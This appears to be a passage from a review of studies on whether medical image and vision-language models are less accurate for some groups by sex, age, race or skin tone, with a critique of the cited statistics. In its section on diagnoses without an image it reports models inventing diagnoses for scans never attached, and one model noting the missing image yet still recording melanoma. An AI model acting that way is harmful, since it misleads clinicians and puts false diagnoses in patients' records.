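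On MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero wrongly gave ill patients the "no finding" label more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40. The rates were higher still for some combinations, such as Black women. Among women, the underdiagnosis rate was about 20 points higher at ages 18 to 40 than over 80. Each of these two groups had more than 25,000 images, so chance cannot explain the gap. Yang and colleagues report similar patterns for pneumonia and lung opacity, in other collections, and in a second model, KAD, which adds a structured map of medical knowledge to the training.

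Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found that image classifiers underdiagnosed the same groups more often, and an objection to that finding also applies here. Groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, which a single cut-off can produce when disease rates differ between groups. Yang and colleagues found such differences in MIMIC-CXR. CheXzero was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the group sizes in the analysis match those of the whole collection, so the model had probably already seen many of these X-rays with their reports.

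Training on text does not seem to cause the gaps. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a supervised network trained on disease labels, and found that which model looked fairer depended on the hospital that supplied the images. On MIMIC-CXR test images, the two had almost equal AUCs for "no finding" (85% for CheXzero and 84% for the supervised network), and CheXzero had smaller gaps for every attribute and task. On the other four collections, the supervised network generally had smaller gaps.

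PadChest allowed a test on many more conditions. Among its 39,053 hand-labelled images, 48 findings appeared more than 100 times and were detected with an AUC of at least 70%. Underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of these findings. The rates for patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 findings.

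The result for sex is weaker evidence than it looks because some findings were rare. Suppose a finding appears in 50 women and 50 men, and the model misses 30% of cases in both sexes. Chance would produce a gap of more than 5 points nearly 60% of the time. With 1,000 cases instead of 100, that would happen about 8% of the time. The result for age is harder to explain by chance. Even for a finding with only 100 cases, spread over the age bands like the rest of PadChest, chance would produce a gap above 20 points only about a quarter of the time, but gaps that large appeared 45 times in 48.

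The most extreme figures come from small groups. For tracheostomy tubes, the model detected every tube in one age band and none in the other, a gap of 100 points. In total, 163 images showed these tubes, and perhaps 14 of those were of patients aged 18 to 40. A tube in the windpipe is also not a disease, so "underdiagnosis" is a poor term for missing one.

### The comparison with radiologists

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 images from CheXpert's test set. The model's AUC was 93.8% for pleural effusion, 91.9% for lung opacity and 91.7% for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, around the heart). It matched or beat the radiologists on overall accuracy, but its underdiagnosis gaps between groups defined by sex, age and race were larger than theirs, especially between white men and Black women. On VinDr, which does not record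 race, the model's gaps were again larger than the radiologists'. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues add that the radiologists also showed biases.

The comparison by race is based on very few patients. If the test set has the same mix as CheXpert overall, it contains about 36 images of Black patients, 15 of them of Black women. Only patients who are ill count towards underdiagnosis, so one missed case changes the rate for Black women by at least 7 percentage points. The researchers also averaged the three radiologists' assessments, which reduces noise in the radiologists' results but not in the model's.

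Yet the reported P values are extraordinarily small. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, they are about 10⁻¹³¹ for sex, 10⁻¹⁰³ for age, 10⁻⁹² for race and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for white men against Black women. Individual patients could hardly produce the last of these. The researchers used a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which puts two sets of values in order and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. About 238 of the 666 images would be of white men or Black women. With one value per image from the model and one from the averaged radiologists, the smallest possible P value would be

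$$
\frac{1}{\binom{476}{238}} \approx 10^{-142}
$$

and that would require every value on one side to exceed every value on the other.

A likely explanation is that the test treated bootstrap results as if they were independent observations. The researchers drew 1,000 resamples of the test images to calculate their confidence intervals, and each resample gives a new value for the gap. The article doesn't say which values the test ranked, but the numbers fit this explanation. If a rank-sum test compares $n$ resampled gaps for the model with $n$ for the radiologists, and the model's gap is larger in a share $q$ of all pairs, the test statistic is

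$$
z = \left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{12n^2}{2n+1}}
$$

With 1,000 resamples on each side, a P value of 10⁻²⁰⁶ corresponds to $z = 30.7$ and $q = 0.90$, meaning the model's gap would be larger than the radiologists' in 90% of pairs and smaller in 10%. That is closer to an ordinary P value of 0.1. For race, $q$ would be 0.76. Drawing 10,000 resamples from the same patients would push the smallest P value below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

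Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules, gives a worked example in which counting dependent results as independent overstates the sample size about tenfold and makes a non-significant difference significant. A valid resampling test with 1,000 repetitions generally cannot give a P value below 0.001, according to Bioconductor's *Computer exercises on the BOOTSTRAP*.

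Some of the confidence intervals also look too narrow. In PadChest, the gap between women and men for multiple nodules was 24.1 points, with a published 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. Only 102 images showed this finding, so with an even split between the sexes, the interval should extend at least 12 points either way. The radiologists may still have been less uneven than the model. Both read the same images, so a paired analysis might find a significant difference, but the published P values are not good evidence of one.

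### Six models compared by AUC

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (July 2025), Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues avoided the cut-off problem by comparing how well models rank patients within each group. They tested six contrastive models, including CheXzero, on 8,950 images from the MIMIC-CXR test split. They compared each image with a text naming the disease and with "Chest No Findings", and calculated the AUC for six conditions.

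The models differed widely in overall accuracy. The average AUC was 83% for MedCLIP, 81% for MedImageInsight and 78% for CheXzero, but only 67% for BioViL-T, 63% for BioViL and 54% for CXR-CLIP, barely better than guessing. Accuracy also varied with age. The gaps by sex and race seemed smaller, except that results for Asian patients were often much better or much worse than for others. Sourget and colleagues attribute these swings, and similar ones among patients aged 18 to 25, to the small number of patients with each disease in those groups. They chart the group results with 95% intervals but do not state the sizes of the gaps.

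The models may also use chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Five of the six models detected pneumothorax better in patients who also had a drain, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Patients with a drain already have a diagnosis, so these models did worse on the patients who would benefit more from detection.

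*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-ray Image Classification* (2025), a smaller study, removed differences in disease rates between groups by design. It used 1,200 images from ChestX-ray14, with about 50 images for each of six diseases in each of four groups: men and women under 60, and men and women aged 60 or over. After full fine-tuning, the most accurate model, a version of MedCLIP, had an average F1 score of 71.1% for younger men and 52.0% for younger women. Another model, GLoRIA, had much more even scores, between 47.1% and 50.9%, but did no better than MedCLIP in any group.

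The test set had only about 60 images per group, so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points between two groups. The 19-point gap between younger men and younger women is barely outside that range, and it is the largest of several possible comparisons. Fine-tuning on balanced data did not reliably make the models fairer. The study measured equalized odds as the average of the gaps in the two error rates. Between men and women, this average rose from 2.3% to 6.8% for this version of MedCLIP and fell from 2.9% to 1.4% for GLoRIA.

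### Sex, age and race in the embeddings

A model can treat groups differently only if something in the image is related to the group. Yang and colleagues tested for such information using a linear probe on CheXzero's frozen image encoder. They chose 480 MIMIC-CXR images balanced by sex, age and race. The probe identified women with an AUC of 92%, patients aged 18 to 40 with 94%, Black patients with 78% and Black women with 83%. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, tried to identify the same attributes from the same images. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

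Results like these depend on the type of probe and the layer it is trained on. Sourget and colleagues also probed CheXzero, and their linear probe reached average AUCs of only 75% for sex, 66% for race and 76% for age. A small neural network trained on the same embeddings reached 93% for sex, so the embeddings contained information about sex that the linear probe missed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that demographic information in the embeddings might drive the underdiagnosis. But as Sourget and colleagues point out, a probe shows only that the embeddings contain this information, not that the diagnosis depends on it. More recent evidence from Rad-DINO, an image-only model, supports this caution. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on different layers of the model and tested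 them on MIMIC-CXR images rebalanced by group. Race was easiest to identify from the late layers, with AUCs of about 95%, compared with 86% to 88% from the early ones. Yet classifiers that used the early layers had some of the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. In that model, at least, measuring how much the embeddings contained about race would not have predicted unfairness.

If a model can infer a patient's group anyway, stating the group in the text might help. Yang and colleagues tried this with text such as "The female patient has pneumonia". The gaps narrowed for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. In zero-shot classification the weights come from the text, so naming the group gives each group a slightly different classifier. This can shift the effective cut-off for one group without affecting the others, but the method doesn't ensure that the shift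 goes in the right direction. Like separate cut-offs, it also requires the clinic to know each patient's group.

### A glaucoma dataset built for fairness research

Luo and colleagues created Harvard-FairVLMed to avoid the unreliable labels and limited demographic records of the chest X-ray collections. It contains one photograph of the back of the eye and one clinical note for each of 10,000 patients who received glaucoma care at Massachusetts Eye and Ear between 2015 and 2022. The records include age, sex, race, ethnicity, preferred language and marital status.

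About 77% of the patients are white, 15% Black and 8% Asian. Women make up 56.3%, and 92.5% of patients prefer English. The average age is 61.

The diagnosis comes from a visual field test, which measures how well the patient sees in different parts of the field of view. Patients count as having glaucoma if their average sensitivity is more than 3 decibels below normal and two other measures are abnormal. They count as healthy if their average sensitivity is at most 1 decibel below normal and the other two measures are normal. Labels defined this way are more objective than labels extracted from reports. But patients between the two limits fit neither definition, so the dataset leaves out many of the borderline cases that are hardest to diagnose.

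The notes average 147 words and often cover medication, test results and family history as well as the image. CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or fragments of words), so Luo and colleagues had language models shorten the notes. They asked for the key details, "including the presence of glaucoma". The models they trained on these summaries received no separate labels, but the text itself often stated the diagnosis.

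Every patient in Harvard Ophthalmology AI Lab's *Harvard FairVLMed with 10,000 Samples* came from a single specialist hospital, so the dataset cannot be used to measure how a model would perform in general screening. Its terms allow only non-commercial research and prohibit any use in patient care.

### CLIP and BLIP2 on eye scans

Luo and colleagues tested CLIP and BLIP2 in two versions each: the original, and one with further training on the dataset's images and notes. They used a linear probe on the image features to diagnose glaucoma in 2,000 test patients. The AUCs, in percent, were:

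| Group | CLIP, original | CLIP, further trained | BLIP2, original | BLIP2, further trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 77.3 | 80.3 | 73.8 | 80.1 |
| Women | 74.3 | 77.6 | 70.8 | 77.0 |
| Men | 80.9 | 83.5 | 77.5 | 83.7 |
| Asian | 79.7 | 82.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 |
| Black | 73.6 | 75.7 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| White | 77.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 | 81.0 |
| Hispanic | 69.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.4 |
| Non-Hispanic | 77.5 | 80.5 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
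| Prefers English | 77.3 | 80.8 | 73.4 | 80.6 |
| Prefers Spanish | 84.0 | 74.4 | 76.0 | 83.1 |
| Prefers another language | 75.0 | 66.9 | 76.2 | 69.5 |

The difference between women and men is the most convincing. It is 6 to 7 points in all four models, and by the sampling formula given earlier, chance alone would rarely produce more than about 4. Group size can't explain it either, because women are the majority.

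Black patients had the lowest AUC of any racial group in every model. Asian patients, the smallest group, had the highest, so a group's share of the data does not determine how well a model works for it. The gap between Black and white patients was 4 to 7 points, and chance could produce a gap of up to about 6. Asian patients were only 1 to 2 points ahead of white patients, well within sampling error. The order of the groups was the same in all four models, but this adds little evidence of a real difference because the models were all tested on the same patients. If the Black patients in the test set happened to be hard cases, every model would do badly on them.

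Further training helped every racial group but helped Black patients least. CLIP's AUC rose by 2.1 points for Black patients and 3.4 for white patients, and BLIP2's rose by 4.9 and 6.8 points. The gap between Black and white patients therefore widened for both models, even though the equity-scaled AUC for race improved.

The results for language are too unstable to interpret. Spanish speakers did best in only two of the four models, although Luo and colleagues describe them as the best-served language group. Further training lowered the AUC for Spanish speakers by almost 10 points in CLIP and raised it by 7 in BLIP2. The test set probably contains about 34 patients who prefer Spanish and 16 who prefer another language.

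Zero-shot classification changes which racial group has the lowest AUC, but not which sex. When Luo and colleagues used text queries with CLIP models trained on the same data, white patients had the lowest AUC, as in the earlier ES-AUC example. A larger version of CLIP also did worst on white patients. Women still had a lower AUC than men (64.6% against 72.0%). The two methods share the image encoder, so some of the difference between races must come from how the classifier is built on top of it.

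### Age, sex and race across the studies

Both chest X-ray audits found differences by age, Yang and colleagues in error rates and Sourget and colleagues in AUC. Because AUC does not depend on a cut-off, using the same cut-off for all ages cannot fully explain these differences. Luo and colleagues recorded patients' ages but did not report accuracy by age, so there is no comparable result for glaucoma.

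The two chest X-ray audits seem to conflict on race, although both tested CheXzero on images from the same Boston hospital. Yang and colleagues found more underdiagnosis of Black patients, while Sourget and colleagues found only small gaps between Black and white patients. Both can be right if the models rank ill patients above healthy ones about equally well in each group but give Black patients scores closer to the healthy end. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues had found the same combination of results in an image classifier. However, the two audits used different texts and conditions, so confirming this explanation would require comparing AUCs and error rates on the same predictions.

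The same reason might explain women's higher underdiagnosis rate in chest X-rays, where Sourget and colleagues again found smaller gaps in AUC. It cannot explain the glaucoma result, because there the models were worse at telling ill women from healthy women however the researchers read out the diagnosis.

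## Do models that write answers and reports treat groups differently?

Generative models can take in text about a patient along with the image, such as "a 45-year-old Black woman with a cough". Researchers can therefore test fairness in two ways. They can check whether a model is less accurate for some groups of real patients, as in the audits of contrastive models, or whether its answer changes when only the stated sex or race changes, which is called a counterfactual test. In counterfactual tests with an image, recent models' answers have changed only slightly, or no more than chance could explain. The changes can be very large when the image is missing. Among real patients, the clearest gap in accuracy is by skin tone, while tests on chest X-rays have found little difference by sex.

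### Why the two tests can disagree

A model can pass a counterfactual test and still be much less accurate for one group. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 656 photographs of skin lesions whose diagnoses had been confirmed by biopsy, and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. An answer scored 3 if the right diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing. The researchers submitted each photograph once without mentioning skin type, once with the correct type and twice with a wrong one.

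Stating the skin type in the prompt made no significant difference to accuracy, even when the stated type was wrong. But when the prompt did not mention skin type, Gemini's average score for malignant lesions was 0.65 on the darkest skin and 2.10 on the lightest. ChatGPT's scores were 0.69 and 1.37. Since these prompts gave no skin type, the gaps must come from how the models handle the photographs or from which cancers the patients had. The study included only 48 malignant lesions on the darkest skin and 49 on the lightest, and Bhagwat and colleagues left future studies to determine which diagnoses account for the difference.

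One exploratory result suggests the opposite. For 97 malignant lesions, the researchers compared answers given without a skin-tone label to answers given with the most inaccurate label, such as "very dark" for very light skin. With the wrong label, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list in 10 cases and added it in two (P = 0.043). Gemini dropped it in six and added it in five.

A model can also fail a counterfactual test while being equally accurate for everyone. For example, adding the word "Black" to 100 case descriptions might turn five right answers into wrong ones and five wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy would stay the same, but ten patients would get a different diagnosis because of their stated race. Not every such change is a mistake, since some diseases are more common in some groups and a doctor might take that into account.

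### Changing the stated race or sex

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed counterfactual test in radiology, reported in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They wrote eight versions of each of 286 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic labels and two sexes. They gave these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either with the images or with a written description of the findings. They used three types of prompt. The basic prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis, the self-consistency prompt told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and the chain-of-thought prompt told it to think step by step. Running every combination three times produced 123,552 responses.

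The researchers found 14 significant differences in accuracy: ten with the basic prompt, four with self-consistency and none with chain-of-thought. They concluded that the models are biased and that chain-of-thought prompting may help. But they made 216 comparisons by race and 72 by sex without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 288 comparisons would produce about 14 significant results by chance even if race and sex made no difference. Horiuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the bias, and say they wanted an exploratory study to be sensitive.

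The contrast between prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because significant results come in clusters. With images and the basic prompt, Gemini's accuracy for Hispanic women was 28.9%, higher than for any other group. That figure accounts for three of the 14 significant differences: Hispanic women against white women, Black women and Hispanic men. By a rough calculation that allows for such clusters, at least one of the three prompt types would show no significant differences by chance 5% to 10% of the time. The study also did not directly test whether the gaps were smaller with chain-of-thought. Odds ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.19 with the basic prompt and from 0.89 to 1.12 with chain-of-thought.

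Even if some of the differences are real, they are small, at most 3.6 percentage points in any comparison. In contrast, giving GPT-5 the images instead of a written description of them lowered its accuracy by about 30 points, from around 81% to 50%. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

A second study has stronger statistics and includes two newer models. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. The researchers varied only the patient's stated race and sex, keeping age, symptoms and medical history the same. For the main outcomes, they used a stricter significance threshold and accounted for the repeated use of each image.

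All three models changed their recommendations slightly but systematically. Claude gave Black patients a worse prognosis than white patients, by 0.055 on a five-grade scale. GPT-5.4 recommended more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients than for white patients, by 0.052 on a five-point scale, and Gemini did the same for Black patients, by 0.026. An average shift of 0.055 could mean that one patient in 18 gets a prognosis a full grade worse. Saravi and colleagues did not check whether the recommendations were correct, so the results show that the models are sensitive to the labels but don't establish that they make more mistakes for any group.

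The main diagnosis varied far more by model than by stated race. When the prompt gave race and sex as "not stated", GPT-5.4 and Gemini named an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis in about 84% of cases, while Claude did so in 2.6%. Experts had labeled an impacted tooth in 36% of the dataset's X-rays.

Small details of the prompt can also change the answers. GPT-5.4 changed its stated confidence for 369 of the 705 X-rays when the race and sex fields were left out instead of reading "not stated". *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises audits of text-only models in emergency triage, in which swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. Some of those changes might have happened after any small edit to the prompt, or if the same prompt were run twice. Consistent shifts against one group, like those in the dental study,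 are better evidence of bias than a high rate of changed answers.

### Diagnoses without an image

The strongest effects of demographic text appear when there is no image. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one image was attached, but attached nothing. Each prompt asked for a description and a final diagnosis of "my chest X ray", "my brain MRI" or "my skin mole". It either gave no information about the patient or began with one of 12 descriptions, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", which combined two ages, two sexes and three racial labels. Vohra ran each prompt 100 times. The required answer format included a diagnosis field that the model could leave empty.

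Claude never diagnosed a mole it could not see when the prompt did not describe the patient. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 runs, compared with five for a white woman of the same age and none for Black patients. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 12 descriptions and all three types of scan. For chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black patients, its most common diagnosis was sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, which it gave in 77% of runs for both men and women. For white men of that age, its most common diagnosis was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), in 54% of runs. Gemini almost always left the diagnosis field empty and gave no diagnosis in more than 6% of runs for any prompt.

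Vohra measured the effect of each description with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions and $M$ is their average, then

$$
\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}
$$

In Claude's answers about the mole, $P$ is 100% no diagnosis, and $Q$ is 94% melanoma and 6% no diagnosis. Their average is 47% melanoma and 53% no diagnosis, which gives a divergence of 0.83. For comparison, rewording the prompt for the same patient in three ways changed Claude's answers by at most 0.08.

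That comparison makes the result look more robust than it is. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude completely stopped diagnosing melanoma, so the diagnosis had depended on both the word "mole" and one type of patient. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to the wording. For a 65-year-old woman described as "brown", it named the same harmless skin growth in 62% of runs with "mole" and 65% with "lesion".

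These diagnoses partly follow real patterns of disease. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans. Vohra points out that the experiment can't distinguish between a prejudice learned from the training data and an accurate sense of who gets which disease. But accurate knowledge of disease rates would hardly lead to a diagnosis of sarcoidosis in 77% of cases, because most 32-year-olds of any race don't have it. Disease rates also can't justify a diagnosis from an image that doesn't exist.

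The mistake could matter in practice if a scan fails to reach the model. In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. A person reading the explanation would notice the problem, but software that copied only the diagnosis would add melanoma to the patient's record.

### Do the models use the X-ray?

Even when a model is given an image, much of its accuracy can come from the text. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. Average accuracy was 62.6% with the images and 54.0% without them.

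In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested whether models use the image when they answer questions about chest X-rays, and reported the results by sex and age. They asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, then repeated the questions with another patient's X-ray. A model that uses the image should change its answer when the new X-ray has the opposite diagnosis. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes every time. Three other models did use the image, but changed only about half of their correct answers when the diagnosis was reversed. A model given only the question was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two of the five vision-language models.

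The largest difference in accuracy between women and men was 5.9 points, from DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of the text-only models. This model never received the X-rays, so the gap can't reflect worse reading of women's X-rays and must come from differences in the questions about women and men. A similar gap in a model that did receive the images could easily have looked like bias.

How much the models relied on the image also differed somewhat between groups. For Gemma-4-26B, blacking out the area that a radiologist had marked changed 37% of the correct answers for women and 25% for men. Swapping in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis changed 61% of its correct answers for patients under 50 and 48% for those aged 70 or over. For a classifier built on Rad-DINO, the share fell even more with age, from 72% to 53%. This suggests that the models got a larger share of their correct answers for the wrong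 reason when patients were older. But these comparisons do not adjust for which findings each group had, and Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by sex or age when they repeated the swaps on CheXpert.

### The same mix of diseases in every group

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, avoided the problem of unequal questions by giving each group the same findings at the same rates. They drew 6,048 images from ChestX-ray14, with 72 for every combination of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings, and whether the finding was present or absent. They asked five open models whether each finding was present.

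After correction for 16 tests, there was no significant difference by sex or age. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5.1 points, so it could have missed smaller gaps. The paper does not give the sizes of the gaps.

The gaps between diagnoses were far larger. MedGemma-4B, the most accurate of the five, detected 95% of atelectasis cases but only 38% of pneumothorax cases. That difference of 57 points is more than ten times the smallest gap between groups that the study could reliably detect. The models also differed greatly from one another, as their true-positive rates show:

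| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Pleural effusion | 79% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Nodule | 43% | 54% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Pneumothorax | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost every question. For a patient with a collapsed lung, the choice of model and the disease matter much more than any sex or age effect this study could have missed.

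Still, the lack of a demographic gap is only limited evidence of fairness. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no gap between women and men on pneumothorax because they missed all 432 cases. For the better models, averaging over seven diseases could hide a gap in one. Each finding had only 216 positive images of women and 216 of men, so chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 9 points in the true-positive rate.

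Overall accuracy can also hide unequal underdiagnosis. In the earlier example of a shared cut-off, the model missed 10% of ill patients in group A and 40% in group B, but it raised false alarms for 40% of healthy patients in group A and 10% in group B. Because half the patients in each group were ill, the model was 75% accurate for both groups.

When a generative model answers yes or no, its answer depends on a cut-off that nobody chose for that disease. HuatuoGPT-Vision never answered yes for pneumothorax, but it gave "yes" a somewhat higher probability when the disease was present, with an AUC of 64%. Kale and Bajwa also used a linear probe to detect the disease from the model's internal state, with an AUC of 75% on a second dataset that radiologists had labelled. The model therefore had some information about the disease that it did not use in its answers. Larger models did not reliably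 detect the disease either. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters detected 4% of the cases, while a larger MedGemma detected 57%.

Neither Kale and Bajwa nor Lotfinia and colleagues reported results by race, so their studies can't show whether generative models also underdiagnose Black patients, as CheXzero did.

### Written reports

Full reports are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested R2Gen, which writes chest X-ray reports, on images from MIMIC-CXR. They also tested a model that summarises radiologists' findings. One of their measures, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a text shares with the radiologist's version. The other extracts 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture, from both texts and checks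 whether they agree.

Reports for women had better scores than reports for men on both ROUGE and the label-based measures. But ROUGE scores were better for Black patients and patients under 65, while label-based scores were generally better for white patients and patients aged 65 or over. The label-based scores matter more to a clinician, because a report can repeat most of the usual phrases and still leave out the disease.

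Both measures also depend on factors other than the model's quality. Chen and colleagues found that ROUGE tends to be lower when the radiologist's text is longer, and that the label score tends to be higher when a patient has more findings. The correlations are weak (−0.21 and 0.26), but they could contribute to small gaps between groups. The second correlation arises because F1, a common way to score the labels, rises when a disease is more common, even if the model's error rates stay the same. For example, suppose a model detects 80% of cases and gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients in each of two groups. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second have the disease, the F1 scores are 59% and 79%.

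*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no significant differences by sex, age or race for a newer model, UniRG-CXR, and describes its performance as equitable. However, the model's average score was 1.13 for white women and 0.92 for non-white women (higher is better). This gap, about a fifth of the average score, may be due to chance, but a non-significant result is not evidence that the model works equally well for both groups. *FairLLaVA* (2026) proposes a training method for such models and compares groups using equity-scaled versions of report scores.

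None of these scores is designed to detect biased wording. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, a model can give two patients the same diagnosis but add an assumption about one of them, for example that they are unlikely to take their medicine. That could affect how the next doctor treats the patient, even if every finding in the report is correct.

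## Why does accuracy differ between groups?

A model may be less accurate for a group because its training data include too few of those patients, because the disease is rarer or looks different in them, because their labels are wrong more often, or because hospitals scan them differently. The model may also use signs of a patient's group as a shortcut, and training on text can add problems. Several of these causes can affect the same dataset, and fixing one may not fix another.

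Some causes can lower a group's AUC, while others only shift its error rates. For example, a shortcut that adds the same amount to every score in a group changes the error rates but not the AUC. Such a shortcut could help explain CheXzero's underdiagnosis of Black patients, but not the lower AUC for women in the glaucoma data.

### Too few training examples

A model trained mostly on images of men may learn signs of disease that are harder to recognise in women. The best evidence comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained image classifiers on ChestX-ray14, varying the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps. Each training set had 48,568 images, and the researchers matched the number of images of each disease between the sexes.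 They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data.

Models trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when either sex made up 25% of the training data, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set. Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The pattern also appeared in CheXpert and with two other types of network.

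If a shortage of patients from the smaller group is the cause, adding more of them should raise that group's AUC and lower the larger group's little or not at all. The experiment doesn't show whether the share or the number of images matters more, because the total was fixed, so the two rose together.

A shortage of women in the training data is a poor explanation for the sex gaps in existing models. Women make up about 40% of CheXpert and 44% of ChestX-ray14, well above the 25% at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a loss in performance, and they are the majority in the glaucoma data. Shortage might matter more for race, but Asian patients were the smallest racial group in the glaucoma data and had the highest AUC with a linear probe.

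### Disease rates, appearance and labels

Even a model that learned its training data perfectly could be unfair if the data differ between groups. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, describe how this happens using causal diagrams. They divide the information in an image into $X_Z$, the features that the disease causes, and $X_A$, the features that reveal the patient's group. With $Y$ for the label, a dataset is unbiased if

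$$
P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)
$$

In other words, once the signs of disease are known, the patient's group adds nothing to the prediction of the label. Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition:

| What differs between groups | Example of a legitimate difference | Example of an unfair difference | Remedy if unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics changes who appears in the data | Collect more data, rebalance it, or remove group information |
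| How the disease looks | Breast density affects how cancer looks in men and women | Some regions refer patients for ultrasound later in their illness | Collect better data |
| How patients get their labels | Doctors consider age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Labelling software works less well on reports in one language | Relabel everyone by the same standard |

Jones and colleagues suggest deciding whether a difference is fair by asking whether it would still exist in a setting without bias. The data alone aren't enough to tell, because a difference between age groups caused by Alzheimer's disease can show the same statistical pattern as a difference between racial groups caused by unequal access to clinics. A model should use age in the first case but ignore race in the second.

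Differences in disease severity, which belong in the second row of the table, can change a group's AUC. If the women in the glaucoma test set had milder disease than the men, a model would be worse at distinguishing ill women from healthy ones, even if it analyzed both groups' photographs equally well. Comparing women and men with similar vision loss would test this explanation. If it is right, the gap should shrink in that comparison, and changing the training method would be the wrong remedy.

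### When label errors harm one group

Wrong labels do the most damage when a model can recognise the affected group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain this by splitting a prediction by group:

$$
p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)
$$

Here $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that a patient with image $x$ belongs to group $a$. Suppose 80% of patients whose scans have a certain appearance are ill, but the training data label a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy. In that group, only 60% of these scans are labelled ill. A model that can recognise the group learns to predict 60% for it and 80% for everyone else. If the two groups are equally large, a model that can't tell them apart predicts 70% for everyone. With a cut-off of 65%, the first model classifies patients in the mislabelled group with these scans as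 healthy, while the second classifies them as ill.

Jones and Glocker tested how mislabelling patients in one group affects a model's accuracy, using eleven combinations of dataset and patient attribute. They changed the labels of 25% of the ill patients in one group to "healthy", trained ten models on these labels and ten on the originals, and tested all of them on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any combination where a classifier identified the group with an AUC below 90%. As groups became easier to recognise, accuracy fell further, mainly for the mislabelled group. Groups were among the easiest to recognise in chest X-rays, where the AUCs for age, race and sex were 92% or more.

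Sex was hardest to recognise in an eye-photograph dataset, with an AUC of 64%. If sex is also hard to recognise in the glaucoma data, errors in women's training labels would have lowered accuracy for both sexes, so such errors would be unlikely to explain the gap. But larger eye datasets may make sex easier to recognise.

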